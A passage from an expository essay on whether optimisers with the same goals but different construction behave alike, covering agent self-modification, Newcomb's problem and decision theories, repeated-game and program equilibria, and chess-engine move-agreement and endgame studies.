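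Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. The obstacle therefore affects a planner that acts only on proof, but not necessarily a network that acts on estimates. Demski and colleagues build on his observation with theorems about agents that maximise expected utility. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. Under certain assumptions, they prove that agents with one decision theory never strictly prefer to modify themselves.

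The simplest theorem assumes *fairness*, which means that how well a policy does depends only on the behaviour it produces. Every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it. If fairness holds, the two are equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the self-modifying one.

Demski and colleagues say that it would be unfair to punish an agent for running on one kind of processor instead of another, or for being written in C++ instead of Python. But physical conditions often do affect processors differently, and one may overheat where another keeps working. The fairness assumption makes sense for studying whether an agent's reasoning supports itself, but it rules out the differences in construction that matter for the three systems. Demski and colleagues also regard hardware details as unimportant only as long as the hardware runs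 the software faithfully.

They also prove a stronger theorem in which the agent doesn't know what it will do later, only the rule it will use to decide. This theorem limits each self-modification to changing the response to one observation. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choices as well as if it already knew them. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call the limits on self-modification severe and present all their results as preliminary sketches. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a set of informal notes, argues that errors in this estimate add to the final error instead of multiplying, but does not show that an agent with such errors would leave itself unmodified.

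### Agents that include themselves in the world

AIXI can't consider rebuilding itself, because it treats its own policy as outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who looks at the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running his mind. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and no program can compute all of its choices, so none of those worlds can contain AIXI. It could learn that its rewards stop after a hammer falls on a certain computer, but not that it was running on that computer.

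One simple remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version called joint AIXI in a simple world where each observation copies the agent's last action. They prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. No computer could produce these sequences, and joint AIXI might never choose one, so its behaviour in practice is unknown. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, it does learn any world without randomness. Whether it also learns random worlds is an open question.

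Other versions use a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that lets an agent reason about worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach to embeddedness, and a computer could in principle approximate it ever more closely. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how the theory would deal with self-improvement. An agent that can already compute anything it needs has no use for a faster computer, but getting one is among the main reasons for real optimisers to rebuild themselves.

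*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also uses reflective oracles. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves, and they learn about their own behaviour as they learn about everything else. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents give some weight to the true universe from the start, which is the condition for their forecasts to approach the truth.

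These agents also begin with a reason to expect other agents to resemble them. Their prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and similar agents take fewer bits to describe than dissimilar ones. Two unrelated planners of a million bits each take two million bits to describe, while two copies of one planner take little more than a million. If everything else is equal, the agents therefore give the universe with the copies about 2^1,000,000 times as much prior weight as the universe with the unrelated planners.

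This is a fact about the agent's prior, and it doesn't show that real optimisers with the same preferences are alike. According to Meulemans and colleagues, real agents can become similar in two ways. They may share an origin, as when two AI systems start from the same base model, or they may independently find the same solution to a similar task. The heap shares no origin with the network or the planner, so it can resemble them only by independently finding the same solution.

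## Checking the effect of other agents and of decision theory

The taps, doors and batteries in the earlier checks responded only to what an optimiser did. Other agents can also respond to what they expect it to do, or to what they know about how it was built. Its choice may then depend on its *decision theory*, the rule it uses to turn beliefs and preferences into a choice. The choice may also depend on which of several stable patterns of behaviour the other agents have settled into.

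### Newcomb's problem

The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version discussed in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. The open one contains $1,000, and the closed one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

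| | She expected one box | She expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Evidential decision theory* treats a choice as evidence about the rest of the world. If the agent takes only the closed box, the predictor has probably foreseen this, so the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both, it expects 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. So it takes only the closed box, and would do so with any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

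*Causal decision theory* counts only what a choice can cause. The closed box is already full or empty, and the agent's choice can't change that. Suppose a causal agent knows that agents like itself usually take both boxes, so it thinks there is a 1% chance that the closed box holds the million. It expects $10,000 from taking the closed box alone and $11,000 from taking both. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the chance is, so causal agents take both boxes and average $11,000.

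The two agents want money equally, agree about how the predictor works and make no arithmetic mistakes. They still make opposite choices and end up with very different amounts of money.

### Which figure measures a good choice

The disagreement is about how much the agent should expect from taking one box, which is $990,000 on the evidential calculation and $10,000 on the causal agent's. People who favour one box point out that agents who take it nearly always leave rich. Causal theorists reply that this compares agents who face different boxes, and that anyone who found a million in the closed box would have had another $1,000 by taking both. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz states the principle behind this reply, which is that you should never choose an act if you know that it makes you worse off than some alternative you can identify. He also reports Arif Ahmed's argument that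 whatever supports this principle supports a similar one for sequences of choices, and that causal decision theory appears to violate the second principle.

Causal theorists often add that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational agents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can do this. A predictor could give money only to agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would conclude that this is a good way to choose. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision she foresees, not to how the agent reaches it, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

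The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a way to reconcile the two sides. A rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition affects the prediction. Taking one box can still be irrational when the choice comes. On this view, $990,000 is the value of being a certain kind of agent and the extra $1,000 that of an act.

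Rejecting the simple argument for taking both boxes doesn't settle the matter either. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the argument's central principle is false, because an option that is better in every state is sometimes the wrong choice. They still defend taking both boxes, because they think rational choice should aim at the option that is actually the most valuable.

This is a difficulty for the claim about optimisers whichever side is right. Which agent does better depends on the problem, so a defender can't just say, as with the dogmatic AIXI, that the causal agent has less optimisation power. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A causal agent smokes and enjoys it. A simple evidential agent refuses because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, so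 it gives up the pleasure without lowering its risk. (Agents that follow some refined versions of the evidential theory do smoke, but they also take both boxes.) Neither the causal agent nor the simple evidential agent has more power in both worlds, so an observer has to know an agent's decision theory, as well as its preferences and general ability, to predict what it will do.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, *functional decision theory*, that does well in both cases. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. An accurate predictor must in effect compute the same function, so a different output would have meant a different prediction, and the agent therefore takes one box. It also smokes, because whether it has the lesion does not depend on the function's output.

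Proponents of functional decision theory compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but, if both work, give the same answer to the same sum. Two calculators that always give the same answers have the same policy, so they behave alike by definition, and the comparison doesn't support the claim that construction doesn't matter. The theory also requires the agent to recognise which parts of its surroundings compute the same function as itself. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), there is no known method for detecting this from raw data. Two functional agents could therefore disagree about whether something is a predictor or a lesion, and act differently as a result.

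### Whether time removes the difference

If the problem comes up every day, the causal agent may change its behaviour. Suppose the predictor fills today's closed box if the agent took one box yesterday. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 today but loses $1,000,000 tomorrow. A causal agent with any discount factor above 0.001 will therefore take one box every day except the last. It behaves almost exactly like the evidential agent because, in this setup, its choices cause later predictions.

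Suppose instead that the predictor studied the agent's code once, before the first day, and used its predictions to fill all thousand pairs of boxes. The causal agent can't affect what is in them, so it takes both boxes every time. After 1,000 days, it will have about $11 million on average, and the evidential agent will have about $990 million. The gap grows by an average of $979,000 a day. A longer horizon removes the difference only if the agent's behaviour can influence the predictions.

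How an agent learns can also affect its choice here. A network that learned by trial and error, with no theory of causes, might repeat whatever had paid best. If the predictor had been equally accurate during those trials, taking one box would have paid about $990,000 on average, so the network would learn to take one box. A hand-written planner with a causal rule would still take both.

### Rewriting the decision theory

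A causal agent that can modify its own code has another way to get the million. Yudkowsky and Soares note that such an agent would eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box, as long as it came before the prediction. The commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. Changing the agent's code would have the same effect, so one might expect every capable causal agent to rewrite itself to take one box.

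The rewrite doesn't go that far. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at seven in the morning. If a predictor examines it at eight, the new code affects her prediction, so a disposition to take one box is worth about $979,000. If a predictor examined it at six and worked out then what it would become, the new code can't affect her prediction, and a disposition to take one box would only lose the agent $1,000. By the agent's own standards, the best new code therefore takes one box with the eight o'clock predictor and both boxes with the six o'clock one.

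Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a reference site about AI, describes this successor. The successor treats the moment of its creation as special, and any further agents it creates will treat that same moment as special. Some of the original causal theory therefore remains however many times the code changes, whereas an agent that started with functional decision theory would treat both predictors alike.

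The agent has a motive to write such an odd exception into its code, because the exception is worth $1,000 whenever someone has predicted its choice from earlier information. This motive disappears if the agent expects no such predictors, or if the exception is too much trouble to write. So what a causal agent turns itself into depends on the problems it expects to meet. For example, if it expected large rewards for choosing alphabetically, it might rewrite itself to do that.

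In many worlds the trace will probably fade, since over a long horizon most predictors will rely on recent information. But old code can be stored indefinitely, and a single old copy can matter a great deal. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes Retro Blackmail, in which a rogue researcher obtains a causal agent's original source code and threatens to release a virus unless it pays. The agent can modify itself before he decides whether to go ahead, and it would do better to make sure that it won't give in. But it sees no causal connection between the modification and what the researcher concludes from the old code, so it leaves itself willing to pay. The same paper argues that evidential agents have a similar instability.

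Causal theorists need not regard the trace as a defect. In their view, a prediction made at six o'clock is as fixed at seven as any other fact about the past, so it makes no sense to give up $1,000 because of it. If they are right, the functional agent is the one that should change. Either way, the two agents can keep behaving differently as long as anyone acts on old predictions.

### Which side to drive on

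Other agents can leave a choice undetermined even if they predict nothing. The earlier example of traffic rules involved two governments. Suppose instead that two drivers meet every day on a narrow road. If one keeps left, the other does best to keep left too, and the same is true of right. Each convention is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

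An optimiser therefore has to know what other agents do. A planner in Britain drives on the left, while its exact copy in France drives on the right. This is a harder problem than a tie between two equally good plans, because a driver who chooses the side others don't use crashes.

A longer horizon doesn't reduce the number of equilibria. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, proves that any sequence of equilibria of a single round is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The drivers could keep left on some days and right on others, as long as both follow the same calendar. There are at least 1,024 such calendars over ten days, and each further day doubles the number. Real drivers nearly always stick to one side because a constant rule is easier to learn and remember. This depends on the drivers and their history, and doesn't follow from their wish to avoid a crash.

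### The folk theorem

All the calendars are equally good for the drivers, but in other repeated games the equilibria differ greatly in value. The standard example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two players gains by acting selfishly, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does. In the chapter's version, two construction firms bid for a series of contracts, and each can bid high (cooperate) or low (defect). If both bid high, each gets 3 points. If both bid low, each gets 1. If only one bids low, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

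In a single round, defection is better whatever the other firm does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Now suppose the contracts keep coming, and each firm cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Let δ be the discount factor. A firm that cooperates averages 3 points per round. A firm that defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is a discounted average of

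5(1 − δ) + δ = 5 − 4δ

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means the discount factor δ is at least 0.5. Defecting averages 4 when δ is 0.25, more than the 3 from cooperating, but only 2 when δ is 0.75.

Permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. If the other firm will always bid low, bidding high only turns a 1 into a 0. More patient firms can sustain further patterns as well, if any departure from the pattern leads to permanent defection:

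| Pattern | Average points for very patient firms | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1 and 1 | None |
| They take turns to defect while the other cooperates | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 and 3 | 0.5 |
| One always cooperates, and the other defects every second round | 1.5 and 4 | About 0.84 |

The last pattern is unfair, but the firm that always cooperates still gets more than the 1 point it would get in a price war, so it has no reason to break the pattern.

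The general result is called the *folk theorem*. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states that any outcome can arise in an equilibrium if it gives every player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them, provided the players discount the future little enough. The paper proves that in two-player games this holds even if the players must have a reason to carry out their threats when the time comes.

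Patience therefore has the opposite effect here from in the growth model, where it drew two planners towards the same path. In the contract game, patient firms can settle into a price war, a fair arrangement or an unfair one, so two pairs of firms with the same preferences and power might end up in different patterns permanently. Even a long record of behaviour may not reveal much, since *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that equilibrium reasoning rules out almost nothing an observer could see over a finite part of an endless game.

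Strategies that each work well against themselves can also do badly against each other. Suppose a firm that is used to taking turns starts by bidding low against a firm that cooperates until someone defects. The second firm retaliates in round two, and the first mistakes this for its partner's turn. In round three both bid low, and the first firm now retaliates as well. Each then gets 1 point per round for ever, although it would have done far better against a copy of itself. Engineers could produce this result by training two networks in separate markets, even if both networks have the same goals.

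A fixed end date may not remove the problem. If both firms know that there will be exactly 1,000 contracts, and each is sure that the other is rational, both defect in the last round because they have no future to protect. They then have nothing to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect throughout. But Fudenberg and Maskin show that if each firm thinks there is a small chance that the other is irrational in some particular way, a long game with a fixed end can again have nearly any of the outcomes of the endless one. Which outcomes are possible depends on the kind of irrationality the firms suspect. If a firm suspects one kind in networks and another in hand-written planners, a difference in construction could change the outcome even though both systems are perfectly rational.

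### Programs that read each other

Construction matters more directly when agents can inspect one another. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a computer program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program can read the other's text before it acts. Suppose both players submit this one:

- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
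- Otherwise, defect.

The two programs match, so both cooperate, and with the firms' payoffs each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game has only one round. Tennenholtz proves that similar programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold that player down to. Readable code can therefore sustain cooperation much as patience does, and it leaves just as many outcomes possible.

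A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect against almost every opponent, including one that behaves identically but has an extra comment in its code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore look for programs that respond to what their opponent will do rather than how its code is written. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its rules of proof are reliable, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

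When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle to trusting a successor, here resolves the deadlock. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does:

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. In symbols, □A → B.
2. In the same way, □B → A.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then each of A and B is provable, so by steps 1 and 2 both are true. In symbols, □(A and B) → (A and B).
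4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove step 3 can prove "A and B".

Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different rules of proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies the same argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. A player who replaced one of them with a program that defects would make the proof impossible and would get 1 point instead of 3.

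FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which earns it 3 points when defecting would have earned 5. PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. But Barasz and colleagues find several obstacles to defining a best program of this type, so two equally able programmers may have good reasons to submit different ones.

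FairBot's proofs partly support the claim about optimisers, because they let differently written programs cooperate. But they require code that an opponent can read and reason about. A hand-written planner may have such code. A trained network is a vast table of numbers, which makes it much harder to prove anything about its behaviour, and the heap of matter has no code at all. Suppose two planners run FairBot and cooperate, and someone replaces one of them with a network that has the same preferences and the same power. The remaining planner finds no proof that the network will cooperate, so it defects, and the network's best response is to defect too. Each player's score falls from 3 points to 1 because of how the network is built.

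### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents rarely have full access to each other's code, and neural networks are poorly suited to reading it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that if two networks read each other, at least one has to take in a network at least as large as itself. Most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. The paper therefore studies agents that observe only a single number, which indicates how different the two agents' policies are.

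In their simplest example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold for its agent. The agent observes the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if this total is no greater than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0 and the total is never above 1, so both agents always cooperate.

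Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.8, so that the gap is now 0.2. Its agent cooperates 60% of the time, but the other agent's cooperation also falls, to 80%. The first player gains 0.4 points from its own defections and loses 0.6 from the other's, so its average falls from 3 to 2.8. Cooperation is therefore stable, but so are permanent defection and any pair of equal thresholds between 0 and 1.

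Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting too: any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. They also consider games like the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's action adds a fixed amount to each score. In these games, under certain conditions on the measure, any equilibrium that can't be improved for one player without hurting another must give both players the same payoff. One of the conditions is that an agent never looks more similar to another policy than to its own copy. This result rules out lopsided bargains, but two equal players may still end up defecting permanently.

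They tested the idea with neural networks in a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation scored −1 for each player and full defection −5. In 26 runs, the networks started from random settings and took turns learning the best response to each other. They generally ended up defecting against each other, with an average score of about −5.3. In another 28 runs, each network first practised cooperating with copies of itself and defecting against random opponents. In 26 of these, the networks ended up partly cooperating, and the average score over all 28 was about −2.8.

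The networks had the same task and learned in the same way once they met, but their earlier practice largely determined whether they cooperated. This is direct evidence that training can select an equilibrium. However, the game was artificial, and the networks that had practised became less cooperative as they kept learning against each other.

Whether a network and a planner could cooperate in this way depends on what the number measures. In the experiment, it was based on the policies' outputs, so a planner that gave the same outputs as a network would have counted as similar. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that real agents might instead notice that the same code base or a similar learning procedure produced them both. Two networks from one developer would then recognise each other as similar, but they would not recognise a planner with the same preferences.

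### Agents that share one goal

The firms conflict because each cares about its own points. If both cared only about the total, the dilemma would disappear. Mutual cooperation yields a total of 6, a single defection 5 and mutual defection 2, so cooperating would be better whatever the other firm did. Neither would need threats, readable code or a measure of similarity to secure cooperation. Their decision theories could still matter if they faced an outside predictor, who might not share their goal.

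Agents that share a goal still have to coordinate. Suppose two robots fill the same tank from two equally good taps, and a tap gives nothing if both robots use it at once. If each picks a tap at random at every step until they separate, they have an even chance of separating each time and waste one step on average. Each can then stay at its own tap, so the loss doesn't grow with the horizon, though nobody can predict which robot will end up at which tap.

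Two exact copies that see the same things and never act at random would do much worse, because they would choose the same tap at every step and collect nothing. A network and a planner that break ties differently might choose different taps immediately. The copies can choose different taps only if they can observe some difference between them, such as a serial number, and already have a rule for using it.

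## What comparisons of existing systems show

Chess offers the clearest test of the claim about optimisers, because the rules fix the objective and programmers have built strong players in very different ways. Before version 12, the engine Stockfish resembled the hand-written planner, searching huge numbers of positions and scoring them by rules that people had written. Leela Chess Zero resembles the network. It learned to judge positions by playing against itself, and its neural network guides a much narrower search.

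Even in chess, the rules do not completely fix the preferences. They rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but leave open whether a guaranteed draw is better than an even gamble between winning and losing. Some engines have a setting called contempt, which makes them avoid draws. Two engines with different contempt settings have different preferences in the sense the claim requires, although both are "trying to win".

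### How often engines choose the same move

*Instrumental convergence* gives no measurements for its claim that strong engines solve problems more alike than weak ones. The best available figures come from hobbyists. According to the computer chess site rebel13.nl, Don Dailey, one of the programmers of the Komodo engine, developed a similarity tester between 2010 and 2012. It gives each engine 8,238 positions and counts how often two engines choose the same move. Most of the positions are quiet and offer several moves that look about equally good, so the test compares single moves in positions where engines are least likely to agree.

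In *Why all Lc0 runs result in such similarity of quiet moves selection?*, Laskos (2019) used this tester to check whether strength makes engines alike. He gave Stockfish increasing time and computing power and compared its moves with those of late Leela networks from four training runs. He also included an early Leela network and several other classical engines, which use hand-written scoring rules.

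| Stockfish's time per move | Agreement with four late Leela networks | With an early Leela network | With four other classical engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds, one processor core | 50% | 43% | 48–52% |
| 0.5 seconds, four cores | 53–54% | 44% | 46–51% |
| 3 seconds, four cores | 56% | 43% | 44–47% |

With more time, Stockfish agreed more often with the strong networks but not with the weak one. It agreed less often with the other classical engines, which still had only a tenth of a second. At three seconds, it chose the same move as a late Leela network 56% of the time and as its own fastest version 55% of the time.

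The claim predicts this pattern. The comparison with the weak network makes the result more convincing, because it rules out the possibility that Stockfish agrees more with every system when given more time. But the effect is small, since 30 times as much time on four times as many cores raised agreement by only six percentage points. The other classical engines never got more time, so the test doesn't show whether they would have changed in the same way.

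In August 2019, Laskos reported in *What the heck happens here?* that Leela networks with one second per move agreed with a slow Stockfish on 58–59% of moves. The classical engines' results, including those for the slow Stockfish, match the May results exactly, even though the post gives different thinking times. He probably reused the old runs, in which case the increase came from Leela's extra time. One Leela network's agreement with the slow Stockfish rose from 54% to 59% when the network's time per move increased from a fifth of a second to one second. Giving Stockfish 30 seconds raised agreement by less than one percentage point.

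The two engines therefore still disagreed on about two moves in five. Some of this disagreement was not caused by differences in how they were built, because the two slowest versions of Stockfish, which ran the same program, agreed on only 72% of moves.

### How much agreement is possible

Perfect players would not always agree either. Later in the May discussion, Ferdy and Laskos (2019) tried to estimate how often they would agree. Ferdy had Stockfish score the two best moves in each test position. In about 60% of the positions, the scores differed by less than a quarter of a pawn.

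Laskos worked through an imaginary case in which 60% of positions have one best move and 40% have two. Two perfect players who break ties at random would agree on 60 + 40/2 = 80% of moves. A weaker player who finds the single best move 70% of the time, and one of the two best moves 80% of the time, would agree with a perfect player on 0.7 × 60 + 0.8 × 40/2 = 58% of moves.

Another participant, Uri Blass, objected that many positions, perhaps most, have more than two moves that lead to the same result. If 40% of positions had one best move and 60% had three, two perfect players choosing at random among the best moves would agree on only 60% of moves, about as often as Stockfish and Leela did. So the measured rate could mean that the engines are far from perfect play or that they already agree almost as often as perfect players would.

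It is also unclear what counts as a tie. Laskos recalled selecting opening positions that Stockfish scored within 0.05 pawns of level and having Leela score them. Leela's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 pawns, so they often showed a clear advantage where Stockfish's showed almost none. The engines had the same objective but different estimates of which positions lead to a win. A participant in the August discussion added that even truly equal moves can differ in practice. In a drawn position, every correct move leads to a draw against a perfect opponent, but some make a real opponent more likely to err.

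Small differences in move choice soon lead to different games. Suppose two engines each play the same opponent, which always gives the same reply to the same move. If the engines agree on 60% of moves, and agreement on one move doesn't affect the next, the chance that their games are still identical after ten moves is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With 90% agreement, it is about 35%. Real games contain forced moves, so they would stay identical for longer. Still, over a long game the two engines usually reach different positions, even if both go on to win.

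### Engines with a common origin

Leela's networks agreed with one another far more often than with Stockfish. In the May test, the late networks from the four training runs agreed on 70–77% of moves. One of them was much smaller, with 10 blocks of layers instead of 20, and it still agreed with the others on 70–71%.

The early network agreed with the late ones on 49–51% of moves. It agreed with the late network from its own run no more often than with those from other runs, so training time affected move choice more than the run did.

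This is good evidence that separate runs of one training method can lead to similar players, but it doesn't prove that their strength makes them similar. All the networks, including the early one, ran in the same program with the same search method, so the program and search can't explain the rise from about 50% to more than 70%. The shared training method might explain it, if it makes every network tend to choose the same move even where another would be just as good.

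Such habits would matter, because Leela's search rarely changes its network's first choice in the opening. Laskos, in *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela*, compared that first choice with the engine's move after a search. They matched in 80% of positions after a half-second search and in 77% after five seconds.

A change in Stockfish's design allows a more direct look at the effect of construction. From version 12, Stockfish also scored positions with a small, shallow neural network. The Komodo engine made a similar change in a version called Dragon. *Maybe not the best diversity of strongest chess engines under development* (Laskos, November 2020) compared the old and new versions of both engines on a different set of positions.

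| Engine and time per move | How it scores positions | Agreement with Leela | Agreement with Stockfish 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11, 0.1 seconds | Hand-written rules | 55–57% | – |
| Komodo 14, 0.1 seconds | Hand-written rules | 53–54% | 62% |
| Komodo Dragon, 0.1 seconds | Neural network | 63–64% | 57% |
| Stockfish 12, 0.1 seconds | Neural network | 66–67% | 56% |
| Stockfish 12, 1 second | Neural network | 70–72% | 55% |

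Stockfish 12 agreed more often with Leela than with its own predecessor or with a copy of itself that used a different neural network, Night Nurse. Stockfish 12 and that copy chose the same move 63% of the time. Sharing a search program therefore did not guarantee similar moves, and the choice of move depended heavily on the part of the engine that scored positions.

The new versions with neural networks were also stronger, so their similarity in the table could come from their construction, their strength or both. A better test would first make the engines equally strong and then compare their moves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) did the first step. To match Leela's strength, Stockfish had to examine about 81,000 positions when it used its neural network and about 4,100,000 when it used its hand-written rules. The paper used these settings to check whether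 each engine was consistent with itself, for instance on mirror images of the same position, rather than to compare the engines' moves with each other.

Engines may also choose the same moves because they share methods and data. In the November discussion, the programmer Andrew Grant noted that the networks in Komodo and Stockfish appeared to come from the same training code. He thought differences in the scores used for training had kept the two engines at least somewhat distinct. Engines trained on the same examples may repeat the same arbitrary choices, and an observer who counts only matching moves would mistake this for the effect of a common goal.

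rebel13.nl shows how much a common origin can matter among classical engines. Its authors compared 135 engines, which gave about 9,000 pairs, and let each engine look only one move ahead. They did so because they suspected that deep searches make engines choose similar moves, which would hide differences in how they score positions. Apparently unrelated engines agreed on about 30–40% of moves. Versions of Stockfish one year apart agreed on 74%, five years apart on 50%, and nine years apart on 39%, which is no more than for strangers.

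Some chess engines became much more like Stockfish as they became much stronger. Shredder 12 agreed with Stockfish 7 on 45% of moves, while Shredder 13, rated more than 300 points higher, agreed on 65%. The site suggests that programmers borrow from stronger engines. The agreement figures alone can't prove this, because engines that independently found better rules might also become more alike.

But an engine can be strong without this kind of similarity. Komodo 8 was rated 3,235, almost the same as Shredder 13 at 3,270, yet the site found no close match for it among the other engines. The test also limits the search to one move, so it compares the engines' scoring rules rather than the complete optimisers and leaves out much of what makes an engine strong.

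Human chess players and chess engines are also differently built optimisers. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) created versions of Stockfish of varying strength by limiting how far it could look ahead, and found that they matched human moves 33–41% of the time. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* found that human and engine choices overlap by just over 60% on average in openings, where only a few moves are popular. Neither comparison tests the claim well, because people and engines differ in strength, and people may also play for enjoyment or to set a trap.

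### Endgames with known answers

Computers have solved every chess position with up to seven pieces, so we know exactly which moves win in these positions. In *Uniqueness in chess studies*, Haworth, Bleicher and van der Heijden (2011) used these results to check the main lines of published chess studies, which are puzzles meant to have a single solution. They checked positions with up to six pieces and White to move.

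| Winning moves available to White | Share of 158,716 positions where White should win |
|---|---|
| Only one | 52.9% |
| Several, with one that wins fastest | 37.4% |
| Several, with a tie for the fastest | 9.7% |

Even in puzzles composed to have one answer, White had more than one winning move in 47% of positions, and those positions had between five and six on average. Two perfect players who each picked a winning move at random would agree only a little more than 60% of the time.

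A small change in preferences greatly changes how often two perfect players must choose the same move. Two who want to win as quickly as possible must agree in 90% of the positions, because only one move is fastest in those. Two who only want to win must agree in just 53%. Both pairs always win, but a preference for speed breaks most of the ties between winning moves.

The number of moves that succeed also depends on the best available result. In endgame studies where White can at best draw, only one move secured the draw in 88% of positions. There were fewer ways to succeed at this harder task, which is consistent with the small-target argument. Ordinary endgames probably allow more choice than these puzzles, whose composers tried to eliminate alternatives.

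Haworth and his co-authors also counted how many times in a row White must find the only successful move. Any two perfect players would make the same moves as White during such a sequence, but could choose different ones once it ended. The longest sequence lasts 43 moves among studies that end in a draw and 23 among those that White wins. But of 34,852 sequences in the winning studies, 42% were a single move long and fewer than one in 200 lasted ten moves or more.

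Real engines come very close to perfect play in simple endgames. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela on three- and four-piece endgames and counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result. Without search, a network from very early in training made mistakes in 8.9% of queen-against-rook positions, and a strong network made them in 0.25%. With a 400-step search, the strong network's rate fell to 0.003%.

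In one of their examples, two king moves win, but Leela at first preferred a third that only draws. After about 12,000 search steps, it switched to one of the winning moves. An engine that chose the other winning move would have been just as correct, so being strong enough to find a win doesn't determine which winning move an engine plays.

In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) set both chess engines to the same nominal rating of 2,850 and tested their networks, without search, on endgames with three to five pieces. In more than 12 million winning positions, Stockfish gave up the win 1.47% of the time and Leela 1.32%. In drawn positions, Stockfish made a losing move 1.67% of the time and Leela 1.07%.

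Both systems must have kept the win in at least 97% of those winning positions, even if they never made a mistake in the same one, so their outcomes almost always matched. The study didn't count how often they chose the same move, but the chess puzzles suggest that two engines can preserve a win in different ways.

The similar overall error rates also conceal different weaknesses:

| Winning endgame | Stockfish's mistakes | Leela's mistakes |
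|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | 4.34% | 3.36% |

Stockfish made about seven times as many mistakes as Leela in the first endgame, and Leela made more than four times as many as Stockfish in the second. Nobody could have predicted this from the engines' similar error rates alone. In the four endgames where Sadmine and her colleagues added a search of up to 400 steps, both engines made far fewer mistakes and the gap between them narrowed, so greater power reduced the effect of their different weaknesses.

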